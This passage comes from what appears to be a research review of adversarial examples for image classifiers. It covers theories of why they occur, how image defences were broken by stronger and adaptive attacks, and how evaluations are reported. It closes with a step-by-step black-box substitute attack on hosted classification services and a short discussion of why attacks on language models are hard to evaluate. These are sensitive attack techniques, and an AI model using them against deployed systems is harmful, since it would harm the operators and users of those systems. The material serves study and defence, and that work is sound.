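The same paper tests the idea that each network has its own quirks, which averaging several networks would remove. The researchers trained twelve maxout networks on MNIST with different random seeds and combined them. At ε = 0.25, the ensemble's error rate was 91.1% on examples designed to fool the whole ensemble and 87.9% on examples designed to fool only one member. Individual quirks therefore explain very little here, although the twelve networks shared an architecture and a training set, which is the easiest case for transfer. Using a model that also learns what real digits look like did not help either. Its error rate rose from 0.88% on unaltered digits to 97.5% under attack.

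### High dimension is not enough

The linear account relies on the input having many features, so that tiny changes to each add up to a large change in the score, w·η. Tanay and Griffin point out that the original score, w·x, is also a sum over all the features. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as an image grows, the ratio of w·η to w·x stays constant.

They checked this by enlarging MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which multiplies the number of features by 51. A linear support vector machine had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes. Fooling it on 99% of the digits took a perturbation with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both correspond to a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel, so the larger images were no easier to attack. But enlarging a digit adds pixels without adding information, so the test provides little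 evidence about images that contain many independent weak clues. The objection also doesn't affect the attack's advantage over random noise, which grows with the square root of the number of features.

Their second counterexample, a linear classifier with no adversarial examples, shows that linear behaviour in 10,000 dimensions is not sufficient to cause them. Every image has 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise on the left half. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine trained on 5,000 images of each class learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. To change its answer, an attacker has to shift the right half through grey towards the other colour, so a person would see the class change too.

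Tanay and Griffin propose that small changes fool a model because of the angle of the boundary between classes. Real images occupy a small part of the space of possible images, and in some directions they hardly vary. A classifier can depend heavily on such a direction without making more mistakes on real images.

A classifier might tell cats from dogs using two features, x₁, which is close to +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and x₂, which is always within a few thousandths of zero. The scores x₁ and x₁ + 100x₂ both separate the classes perfectly, because 100x₂ rarely exceeds a few tenths. But with the second score, an attacker can change a cat's score from 1 to −0.1 by lowering x₂ by only 0.011. With the first, the attacker would have to move x₁ by more than 1. The second score's boundary is tilted so far that it is almost parallel to the x₁ axis, the direction in which the data vary most. In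 a calculation with normally distributed data, Tanay and Griffin tilted a boundary from 9 to 81 degrees along a direction with a millionth of the variance of the other, and only 0.2% of the labels changed.

They attribute the most extreme tilting to overfitting. In their experiments with linear support vector machines, stronger regularisation (a penalty that keeps a model simple) reduced it. The mathematics covers only linear classifiers. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the idea to deep networks, conjecturing that adversarial training removes the tilt.

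Tilted decision boundaries can explain transfer only if different models' boundaries tilt in the same directions. If overfitting alone caused the tilt, models trained on different images should have boundaries that tilt differently, and transfer should be weak. Strong transfer between such models would suggest that the directions reflect something real in the data.

### Training on labels that look wrong

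Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that these directions do carry real information. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, and write the two classes as y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

average of y·f(x) > 0

It is robustly useful if this average stays positive even after an attacker has chosen the worst permitted perturbation δ for every image:

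average of the smallest possible y·f(x + δ) > 0

A feature is useful but non-robust if it helps predict the correct label but a small change to the input can reverse what it indicates. The shape of a dog's ears might be robust, while a faint texture might predict "dog" just as well but be easy to reverse. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favor the ears over the texture.

Their main experiment isolates the non-robust features:

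1. Take a training image, say of a dog, and choose another class, say cat.
2. Add a small perturbation that makes an ordinary trained network classify the image as a cat. A person still sees a dog.
3. Label the altered image "cat" and put it in a new training set.
4. Train a new classifier on this set alone, then test it on normal images with correct labels.

In one version the researchers chose the new class at random. In the other they followed a fixed rule, so that every dog became a "cat", for example. They used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

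| Training images and labels | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on normal Restricted ImageNet test images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, new class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

To a person, nearly every label in the new training sets was wrong, so the classifiers must have learned from the perturbations. They also scored above the 10% expected from guessing on normal CIFAR-10 photographs, so the perturbations contained patterns that accompany each class in normal photographs too.

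In a reply in the online journal *Distill*, Gabriel Goh examined whether the perturbations had also nudged robust features towards the new labels. Ilyas and colleagues report his finding that this leakage could account for a small amount of the accuracy in the random version. It cannot account for the results under the fixed rule, because the visible features there still point to the old class. A classifier that relied on them would call every normal dog a cat and score close to zero. The classifier still scored 43.7%, which makes this result more convincing than the higher score in the random version.

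Goh also replied that the definition of "useful but non-robust" features could include a mixture of a useful robust feature and a useless non-robust one. Ilyas and colleagues conceded this, but answered that classifiers trained on such mixtures would not have worked on normal images.

In a reply, Preetum Nakkiran limited the claim further by constructing adversarial examples designed not to transfer to other models. A classifier trained on them did not learn to recognise normal images, so some adversarial examples exploit flaws in one particular model. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, and claim only that non-robust features are enough to cause vulnerability. They also see Nakkiran's result as support for their explanation of transfer, which is that an example fools a second model when both models have learned the same non-robust features.

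They tested that explanation by training five network architectures on the fixed-rule images made against a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images, measured by accuracy on normal photographs, were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. The explanation predicts this correlation, but five architectures is a small sample, and other similarities between the networks could also produce it.

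The philosophical paper *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) accepts that these features are more than overfitting or noise in a particular training set. This makes it hard to explain all adversarial examples by overfitting, but it does not rule out tilting, because a direction in which images vary very little can still contain information about the class.

### More features than dimensions

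Ilyas and colleagues describe which patterns a network uses, but not how it stores them. Several recent papers investigate whether adversarial examples are caused by superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. A layer with 20 dimensions can have at most 20 directions at right angles to each other. If it represents 100 features, some of their directions must overlap, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This interference does little harm as long as few features are active at once, because the network can learn to filter out weak signals.

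An attacker can make the weak signals add up. Suppose a network does not respond to a feature until its signal exceeds 0.2, and 50 other features each overlap with it by 0.1. One of these at full strength contributes 0.1, which is below the threshold. All 50 at a tenth of full strength contribute 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5, and the network responds as if the feature were present. Many small contributions add up, as in the linear account, but here the overlaps between features determine which directions of change fool the network.

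Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that the main cause of adversarial examples may be superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. When features were active more rarely, the networks packed in more of them and became more vulnerable, with a correlation of about 0.99 under one type of attack. Adversarial training reduced the packing.

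The evidence from ResNet18, a real image classifier, is indirect because nobody can yet count its features or change its superposition directly. Gorton and Lewis instead used sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to approximate a layer's activity with a few features from a long list. The autoencoders approximated the activity of adversarially trained networks more accurately, which the researchers interpret as a sign of less superposition. In the last stage of ResNet18, PGD raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, as their account predicts. FGSM raised it only to 128, so not every attack causes a large increase in active features.

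Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, designed a task in which they could calculate the right answer after any change. Each input listed pieces of evidence for several classes, and the correct class was the one with the largest total. A purely linear network had to pass this evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than there were classes. The most damaging perturbation under an L2 limit is:

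δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j)

Wₑ is the matrix that maps the input into the narrow layer, and w_j and w_k are the directions used to read off the correct and the wrong class. Each piece of evidence changes in proportion to its overlap with the difference between those two directions, so evidence for unrelated classes changes too. The perturbations that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with those given by this formula, where 1 means the same direction. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, the class directions became orthogonal and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

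Stevinson and colleagues then changed which pieces of evidence tended to occur together. When the pieces were independent, each training run arranged the classes differently in the narrow layer, and only 5% of attacks transferred between runs. Correlations between pairs of classes raised transfer to 33%. Correlations across all the classes produced nearly the same arrangement every time, and 98% of attacks transferred. The 5% result is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the linear account, since these networks were linear and had learned the same task with over 95% accuracy, yet shared few adversarial examples.

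They also trained vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, with a narrow layer before the output. On CIFAR-10, the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on other classes well when this layer had two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89) but poorly when it had ten (0.16). However, the two-dimensional networks classified only 58.7% of normal images correctly, against 89.3% for the ten-dimensional ones. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that accuracy under attack stayed low and roughly flat in these experiments. Overlap at the output therefore describes the form of an attack better than it explains how vulnerable an ordinary network is. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition can be enough to make a network vulnerable, not that it is necessary.

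### Where the accounts meet

The linear, non-robust-feature and superposition accounts are largely compatible. Small changes can add up almost linearly along directions that carry real but fragile information, and those directions can be easier to exploit when the model stores features in overlapping form. Gorton and Lewis explain the wrong-label experiment by describing the perturbations as interfering combinations of useful features, so a new network can learn something real from them.

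Ilyas and colleagues hold that the data and the permitted perturbations determine whether a feature is robust, but on Stevinson and colleagues' account, the same feature could be robust in a network that stores it separately and fragile in one where it overlaps with others.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to connect the two views. He gave a small reconstruction network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones to represent robust and non-robust features. At all four levels of sparsity he tried, adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features, so it had fewer features to pack in. But the design made this outcome likely, because the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones and the attacker's budget was, by a rough calculation, several times larger than any value a weak feature could take. Shi and colleagues also describe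 a 2025 study by Bereska and others in which the estimated number of features sometimes rose as networks became more robust.

None of the accounts perfectly fits recent measurements of transfer. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that examples made on adversarially trained networks transferred better than examples made on ordinary ones. If shared non-robust features were the only cause of transfer, adversarial training should weaken it, because it discourages networks from using those features. The paper attributes the stronger transfer to adversarially trained networks concentrating on parts of objects that many models use. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also found stronger transfer among adversarially trained networks, even with plain PGD, but weak transfer between them and ordinary networks. Both results suggest that robust networks share weaknesses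 of their own, though the papers disagree about how far those weaknesses extend to other models.

The similarities between models that help an attack transfer can also vary by attack. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) compared classifiers that separate real from synthetic media. A shared underlying network had the greater effect on transfer for one attack, while shared pretraining and training data had the greater effect for another. The study did not measure the classifiers' gradients or internal representations, so it cannot show which mechanism was responsible.

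## Measuring the drop in accuracy: image defences that failed under stronger attacks

Researchers disagree about why adversarial examples exist, but they measure their effect in the same way, by attacking a set of test images and counting how many the classifier still labels correctly. Many defences of the 2010s looked strong by this measure only because their designers had tested them with weak attacks.

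### Computing the drop

Suppose a classifier labels 9,500 of 10,000 test images correctly before an attack and 4,750 after it. Its accuracy falls from 95% to 47.5%, a drop of 95 − 47.5 = 47.5 percentage points. The attack overturned 4,750 of the 9,500 correct labels, so its success rate is 50%. The other 500 images were already misclassified before the attack and count as errors in both accuracy figures.

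The drop in accuracy can mislead if it is reported alone, because a small drop is worth having only if the classifier was accurate before the attack. A classifier that labels every image "cat" has a clean accuracy of 10% on ten equally common classes, and its drop is zero because no attack changes its answers.

The test images are a sample, so every percentage has a margin of error. For a proportion p measured on n images, an approximate 95% interval is:

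p ± 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a measured accuracy of 47.5% on 10,000 images, the margin of error is about 1 percentage point. With only 200 images it is about 7 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 54%, and a five-point difference between two defences would mean little.

This interval accounts only for chance in the selection of test images. Training the same network again also changes the result. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.54 points in accuracy under attack across three training runs of one method. A weak attack is a more serious source of error than either of these, since it always makes the model look more robust than it is, and testing more images does not correct this.

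### When an image counts as robust

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, distinguish two ways to measure a network's robustness. A proof can guarantee a minimum but is hard to obtain for real networks. An attack gives only a maximum, because a better attack might succeed on images where the first one failed.

Two attacks that look equally strong may succeed on different images. Take 100 images that a model classifies correctly, and suppose attack A fools it on the first 40 and attack B on the next 40. Each attack alone leaves an accuracy of 60%. An attacker who can try both fools the model on 80 images, so only 20 are robust. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, therefore advise researchers to run many attacks and use the best one for each image:

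accuracy under attack = average over images of (the lowest result of any attack on that image)

Here a result is 1 if the model is still right and 0 if it is wrong. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses the same rule for five versions of each image, including the unaltered original. Including the original is sensible because an attack sometimes accidentally corrects a wrong answer, and a real attacker would then use the unaltered image.

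Accuracy under attack can never exceed clean accuracy if the researcher counts properly. Yet Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet networks did better on attacked pictures than on unaltered ones because of label leaking.

A classifier that behaves randomly may give different answers to the same image, so testing it requires an extra rule for what counts as a successful attack. Athalye and colleagues also applied a strict test to some of these defences, counting an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

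### Reading a curve of accuracy against ε

Testing a classifier at one perturbation budget, ε, gives one point on the curve of accuracy against ε. The curve starts at the clean accuracy when ε = 0. It should never rise as ε increases, because a larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one does. By ε = 0.5, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, the attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, so the classifier gives them all the same label. With no limit, the attacker can replace the image entirely, and accuracy should be zero.

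An accuracy curve that flattens out well above zero usually means that the attack has stopped working, not that the model resists it. In the FGSM results on ImageNet, for example, error rates barely changed between budgets of 2 and 32 brightness levels. The curves for two defences can also cross, so the one that does better at one budget may do worse at another.

Some attacks look for the smallest perturbation that fools the model instead of working within a fixed budget. One run of such an attack gives an estimate of the whole curve of accuracy against budget, because an image survives a budget of ε only if its smallest successful perturbation is larger than ε.

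### From one step to many

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio's basic iterative method (2016) repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size α and computes a new gradient each time:

x₀ = x, and x_{t+1} = clip(x_t + α·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x_t, y)))

The clipping keeps every pixel within ε of its original value and within the valid range. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the version that Madry and colleagues made standard for images in 2017, does the same from a random starting point within the budget. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the update in terms of the perturbation δ:

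δ_t = proj(δ_{t−1} + α·sign(∇J(θ, x + δ_{t−1}, y)))

If a step moves a pixel outside the budget, the projection, proj, moves it back to the edge. For example, with a budget of 8 levels, a pixel with brightness 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 105 and each step is 2 levels, the first upward step takes it to 107 and the second to 109, which the projection reduces to 108. If the gradient for that pixel then changes sign because the other pixels have also moved, the next step takes it down to 106. FGSM would have set the pixel to 92 or 108 using one gradient computed at the start.

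Ten steps of 2 levels cover 20 levels, more than the full width of the budget, so a pixel can reach either edge from any starting point. An attacker can also run PGD from several random starts and keep any attempt that succeeds. Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000 steps, as many as each search needed to settle. They considered the choice of optimiser far less important than taking many steps. All these methods rely on the gradient, so they fail when it gives no useful direction.

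### Defensive distillation and the Carlini–Wagner attack

A defence masks the gradient if it deprives attacks of useful gradients without removing the adversarial examples. Biggio and colleagues encountered a natural form of this in 2013, when their search stalled on flat regions of a neural network's output. Defensive distillation produced the same effect and seemed to be a breakthrough.

In defensive distillation, the designer first trains a network with a modified softmax, which divides every score by a constant T to make the probabilities less extreme. The designer then uses these probabilities as labels to train a second network, which is the one deployed. According to Carlini and Wagner, this defence cut the success rate of attacks known at the time from 95% to 0.5%.

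The second network also divides its scores by T during training but not in use, so the scores it produces in use are very large. If "cat" leads "dog" by 5 in an ordinary network, softmax gives "dog" a probability of 0.7%, and the loss still has a gradient that an attack can follow. With T = 20, the lead could grow to 100. The probability of "dog" is then about 10⁻⁴⁴, and the loss and its gradient are effectively zero. FGSM and PGD then have no gradient to follow, although the image may be as close as before to the boundary between cats and dogs.

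Carlini and Wagner's attacks work on the scores before softmax. The best-known version, for the L2 norm, looks for the perturbation δ that minimises:

‖δ‖² + c·max(highest score of any other class − score of the target class, −κ)

The first term keeps the perturbation small. The second shrinks as the target class's score approaches the highest score among the other classes, and stops shrinking once the target's score is higher by κ. The attacker repeats the search with different values of the constant c to find the smallest perturbation that works. In the example, the score for "dog" is 100 points behind instead of 5, but changing the pixels still narrows the gap, so the attacker always has a gradient to follow.

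Carlini and Wagner built one attack for each of the L0, L2 and L∞ norms. All three found adversarial examples for 100% of the images, on both distilled and ordinary networks. The researchers measured how hard it was to make a network assign each image to a random wrong class, the easiest wrong class and the hardest, because testing only the easiest would exaggerate what an attacker who wants a particular class can do.

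They also proposed a simple check that needs no gradient from the defended network: use a large κ to produce adversarial examples that fool an undefended network with high confidence, then test whether they also fool the defended one. These examples transferred to the distilled network, so even someone whose direct attacks on it had failed should have doubted the defence.

### Seven defences with obfuscated gradients

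By 2018 designers routinely tested their defences against attacks with many steps, and new defences appeared to withstand them. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences presented that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers reported robustness against an attacker with full access to the model, but none offered a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on gradient masking that resulted from their design, which Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. Their new attacks defeated six of these seven completely and the other partly, within the budgets set in the original papers.

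Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A small change, such as raising the pixel to 0.67, usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding in the forward pass through the network and replaced it in the backward pass with a smooth ramp, which has a usable slope. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps. They called this technique backward pass differentiable approximation.

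Other defences randomly changed the image or the network, so a gradient computed for one random draw was of little use for the next. Athalye and colleagues countered this by averaging the gradient over many draws. One such defence randomly switches off parts of the network, and its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. When Athalye and colleagues ran a longer attack and averaged over ten draws at every step, the defence's accuracy fell to 0% at ε = 0.031, about 8 brightness levels out of 255.

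| Defence | Images | Accuracy its designers reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend, which moves the image towards more typical ones | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Rebuilding the image from small patches, and similar changes | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |

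The last row uses an L2 budget, and the others use an L∞ budget of 0.031. The 32.8% for random resizing counts only images that the network had classified correctly before the attack, so it isn't comparable with the rest. The designers of random resizing had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried it out by averaging over the random choices, and the network gave the attacker's chosen label every time.

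The second row is the most instructive. Adversarial training alone gave about 50% accuracy at this budget, so adding thermometer encoding weakened the network even though it raised the published score. The network had trained on a weak attack and had no defence against a stronger one.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients, each of which should be impossible if the attack is working properly:

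- A one-step attack does more damage than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box attack.
- Accuracy stays above zero when the budget has no limit.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient-based attack finds none.
- A much larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

The thermometer paper's own results showed the second sign. Examples made on another network reduced the defended network's accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack, which should have been stronger, reduced it only to 80%.

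Later researchers treated the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that the list doesn't capture every case, particularly for defences that inject random noise into the network. Athalye and colleagues had already acknowledged that the list was incomplete. Any one of the signs means that a defence should be tested with a better attack, but a defence that shows none may still have a weakness that nobody has looked for. They recommend adaptive attacks, which the evaluator designs after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works.

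### Adversarial training and its sudden collapses

The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. The better known, by Madry and colleagues, treats training as a contest:

find the θ that minimises the average over images of (the highest loss J(θ, x + δ, y) for any δ within the budget)

PGD approximately solves the inner problem, and an ordinary training step then adjusts the weights. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce this defence's accuracy below the level its designers had reported. They measured 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. They add that training on L∞ attacks gives only limited protection against attacks under other norms.

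With the usual ten PGD steps, each round of this protective training takes about nine times as much computation as normal, according to Bartoldson and colleagues. In 2020 Wong, Rice and Kolter showed that a single FGSM step from a random starting point could do nearly as well. In the late-2020 ranking of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, their small network had 43.21% accuracy under attack and Madry and colleagues' larger one had 44.04%.

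Fast training is prone to catastrophic overfitting, the sudden loss of protection against PGD. Suppose the loss on an image starts at 0.5 and rises steadily to 2.0 at the end of the FGSM step, 8 brightness levels away. Training should lower the loss along the whole step. But it can also produce a network whose loss climbs to 3.0 after 4 levels and falls back to 0.2 after 8. One-step training checks only the loss at the end of the step, which has dropped from 2.0 to 0.2, so it reinforces this masking of the gradient. PGD takes smaller steps, stops near the peak and fools the network.

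This explains why the training loss gives no warning, but not why the collapse happens when it does. The setup in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* works very well when training doesn't collapse, but training collapses about half the time. With an added safeguard, all four runs avoided collapse and averaged 50.45% on CIFAR-10, about half a point above the best earlier fast method. Four runs are a small test of the safeguard, because without it there would still be about a 6% chance of all four avoiding collapse. The experiments also ran a ten-step PGD test after every pass through the training data to choose which version of the network to keep, and this test would expose a collapse.

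Fast training is riskier at larger budgets, and a comparison at a small budget can miss this. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports that on CIFAR-100, at 8 brightness levels, a fast method called N-FGSM was about one point behind PGD training, with 22.7% against 23.8%. At 32 levels, PGD training gave 4.1% and N-FGSM gave 0.0%, which is consistent with a collapse.

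### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Designers who choose and tune their own attacks have every opportunity to choose weak ones. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein's AutoAttack (2020) removes most of that choice by running four attacks with fixed settings. An image counts as robust only if it survives all of them:

- The first attack is a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size and raises the usual loss.
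- The second uses the same search with a loss based on a ratio of differences between scores. Multiplying every score by 20 leaves the ratio unchanged, so the trick behind defensive distillation has no effect on it.
- The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- The fourth, the Square attack, tries random changes to square patches and uses no gradient at all, so masking the gradient doesn't stop it.

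RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its 2020 list included four published defences that scored 89% to 94% on unaltered images but 1.35%, 0.28%, 0.26% and 0.00% under attack. A network with no defence also scored 0.00% under attack. Two of the defences had appeared at major conferences after the 2018 study of obfuscated gradients.

A fixed set of attacks misses some weaknesses, and designers may build defences that defeat only those four attacks. RobustBench therefore excludes models that behave randomly, that run an optimisation loop while classifying, or whose gradients are generally zero, since these features tend to obstruct attacks without making the model more robust. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks. In 2020, if an adaptive attack gave a lower accuracy than AutoAttack, the list showed the lower figure.

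### The best results so far

The record on CIFAR-10 has risen a long way since 2018, always for an L∞ budget of 8/255:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| PGD training by Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Leader of the RobustBench list in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, April 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
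| MeanSparse, June 2024 | 93.6% | 75.28% |

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), an audit of RobustBench from July 2026, still lists MeanSparse first. MeanSparse also leads on ImageNet, with 78.80% accuracy on clean images and 62.12% under attack, but the attack budget there is only 4/255. Accuracy drops by about 18 points on CIFAR-10 and 17 on ImageNet, so the attacker overturns roughly one in five correct answers on both. The newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024, so better results may exist elsewhere.

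Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, took networks that others had trained adversarially and added an operation before each activation function. It replaces a feature's value with its average whenever the two are close, on the theory that small variations around the average help an attacker more than the classifier. On CIFAR-10, this raised the accuracy under attack of Bartoldson and colleagues' network from 73.71% to 75.28%, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The operation passes no gradient for values near the average, so this record is a good candidate for testing with an adaptive attack like the one that defeated thermometer encoding.

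Robust models also make more mistakes than undefended models on unaltered images, which can't be seen by comparing a robust model's accuracy with and without an attack. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with undefended ones. On unaltered images, the CIFAR-10 models for the L∞ budget were on average 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, and the ImageNet models were 8.5 points less accurate. For about half of the 186 models, Bunzel used a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. The most robust ImageNet model is 12.2 points less accurate on unaltered images than the best ordinary one, which reaches 91.0%. An operator who expects few attacks may reasonably decide that the protection isn't worth the extra errors.

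### How well people do

In 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* described the gap in robustness between people and machines as astonishingly large. Even when a classifier was more accurate than people on ordinary images, an attacker could often reduce its accuracy to far below that of the least informed person. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the gap on CIFAR-10 is now smaller than the benchmark suggests, partly because people also misclassify some of the attacked images.

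Their model with 73.71% accuracy misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images. Three members of the research team classified those 2,629 images with an average accuracy of about 64%. If they also got the other 7,371 right, human accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%. The same people scored about 25 percentage points higher on the unaltered versions of the 2,629 images, so the attack had made the images harder for them too.

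The researchers judged 727 of the attacked images invalid because they no longer clearly showed their original class. Some had become unrecognisable. In 39% of the 727, most of the people saw an object of another class, and the model predicted that class too. Such an image isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense, because a person wouldn't give the "right" answer either. Without the 727 images, the model's accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

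The estimate of 90% is rough. Only three people were tested, all from the team, and they were not shown the images that the model had classified correctly. The attack was also designed to fool the network, not people. Still, 100% is out of reach at this budget if even some of the images are invalid, and the examples in the paper are convincing. The researchers also trained models of many sizes on different amounts of data and extrapolated the trend, which levelled off near 90% as well. They estimated that reaching human performance with 2024 methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of that year's leading processors.

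### Problems that are harder to measure

Defending CIFAR-10 classifiers against changes of up to 8/255 in each pixel value is about as well defined as a security problem can be. Every image has one label, the allowed change has an exact limit, and attackers can use the gradient to find strong attacks. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out that the field hasn't solved even this problem after a decade of work. They argue that research on large language models is now taking on problems that are less clearly defined and harder to solve and evaluate.

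Their case rests on three differences. With free-form output, evaluators often have to judge whether an attack succeeded, and the automated judges they use make mistakes and can themselves be attacked. No norm limits what the attacker may write, so two studies can test very different attackers with no way to compare them. And because text consists of separate symbols, gradients are a poor guide, and people still find better attacks than programs do. An evaluator who reports that a defence survived therefore can't say how close the search came to the worst case. Companies also update their models without notice, so another researcher may be unable to repeat the test.

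Rando and colleagues respond to the argument that researchers are finally working on real security instead of a toy problem. Everyone knew that a limit on pixel changes was a stand-in for what real attackers do, and that resisting such changes was necessary for security but not sufficient. They accept that demonstrating real vulnerabilities is valuable, but maintain that scientific progress needs narrow problems with exact definitions. The history of image defences supports them. Researchers could expose the failures of 2018 because each paper had reported a budget and an accuracy that others could check, and the rise from 44% to 75% is credible because the test stayed the same. Errors are also easy to count for a text classifier with fixed labels, such as a spam filter, but the size of a permitted change is much harder to define for words than for pixels.

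### What a trustworthy report states

Athalye and colleagues give a model of a complete claim: 90% accuracy under an L∞ limit of 0.031 when the attacker has full white-box access. *Securing Connected & Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), a survey of attacks on self-driving systems, passes on further advice from Carlini and others, including tests with targeted attacks, untargeted attacks and random noise. A reader who wants to check or compare a result needs the following:

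- the clean accuracy of the defended model and of an undefended model of the same design
- the number of test images, how the researchers chose them, and the margin of error
- the norm, the budget and the scale of the pixel values
- what the attacker knows about the model and the defence, and which answers the attacker can request
- every attack used, with its number of steps and random starts, and whether it was targeted
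- accuracy under the best attack for each image, and the denominator of any success rate
- the curve of accuracy against ε, continued until it reaches zero
- the result of an adaptive attack designed for this particular defence
- evidence that people still give the original label to the altered images
- the code and the trained model, so that someone else can try a stronger attack

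## Learning about a hidden model: attacks on hosted image classifiers

Someone attacking a commercial image service has only an account and the answers the service sends back, whereas the researchers who broke the image defences of 2018 could read the weights of every model they attacked. The attacker therefore has to learn how the hidden model behaves before altering an input. In some published attacks on services from MetaMind, Amazon, Google and Clarifai, researchers trained a copy of the hidden model and attacked the copy. In others, they sent many slightly different versions of one picture and tracked how the answers changed.

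### Training a substitute on the target's answers

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, considered an attacker who sees only the label the target gives each input. They uploaded the MNIST training digits to their own accounts at MetaMind, Amazon Machine Learning and Google's Cloud Prediction API, and each service trained a classifier automatically. The researchers could not choose or inspect the training method, so the models were hidden from them. No other customer's model was at risk, and the researchers told the three companies about the attack.

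The attack has six stages:

1. **Collect a few inputs.** These should resemble what the target normally receives. The researchers used 150 MNIST test digits in one experiment and 100 digits that they had drawn with a laptop trackpad in another.
2. **Have the target label them.**
3. **Train a substitute on the labelled inputs.** The attacker picks any type of model that suits the task. The first substitute is poor. In the MetaMind experiments it classified about a quarter of the test digits correctly or fewer.
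4. **Add informative inputs.** The attacker makes a slightly altered copy of each input, which doubles the set, and returns to the second stage. After several rounds the substitute is good enough to use.
5. **Make adversarial examples on the substitute.** The attacker knows its weights, so FGSM works.
6. **Test whether the examples transfer.** The attacker sends them to the target and counts the errors.

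The fourth stage keeps the number of queries down. Each new input is:

x_new = x + λ·sign(∇ₓF(x))

F(x) is the substitute's probability for the label the target gave x, and λ is the step size. The formula looks like FGSM, but the attacker uses the altered inputs to gather more labels. The substitute's output changes quickly in this direction, so the target's label for the new input shows whether the target's output changes there too. When Papernot and colleagues altered inputs with random noise instead, the substitutes failed to learn.

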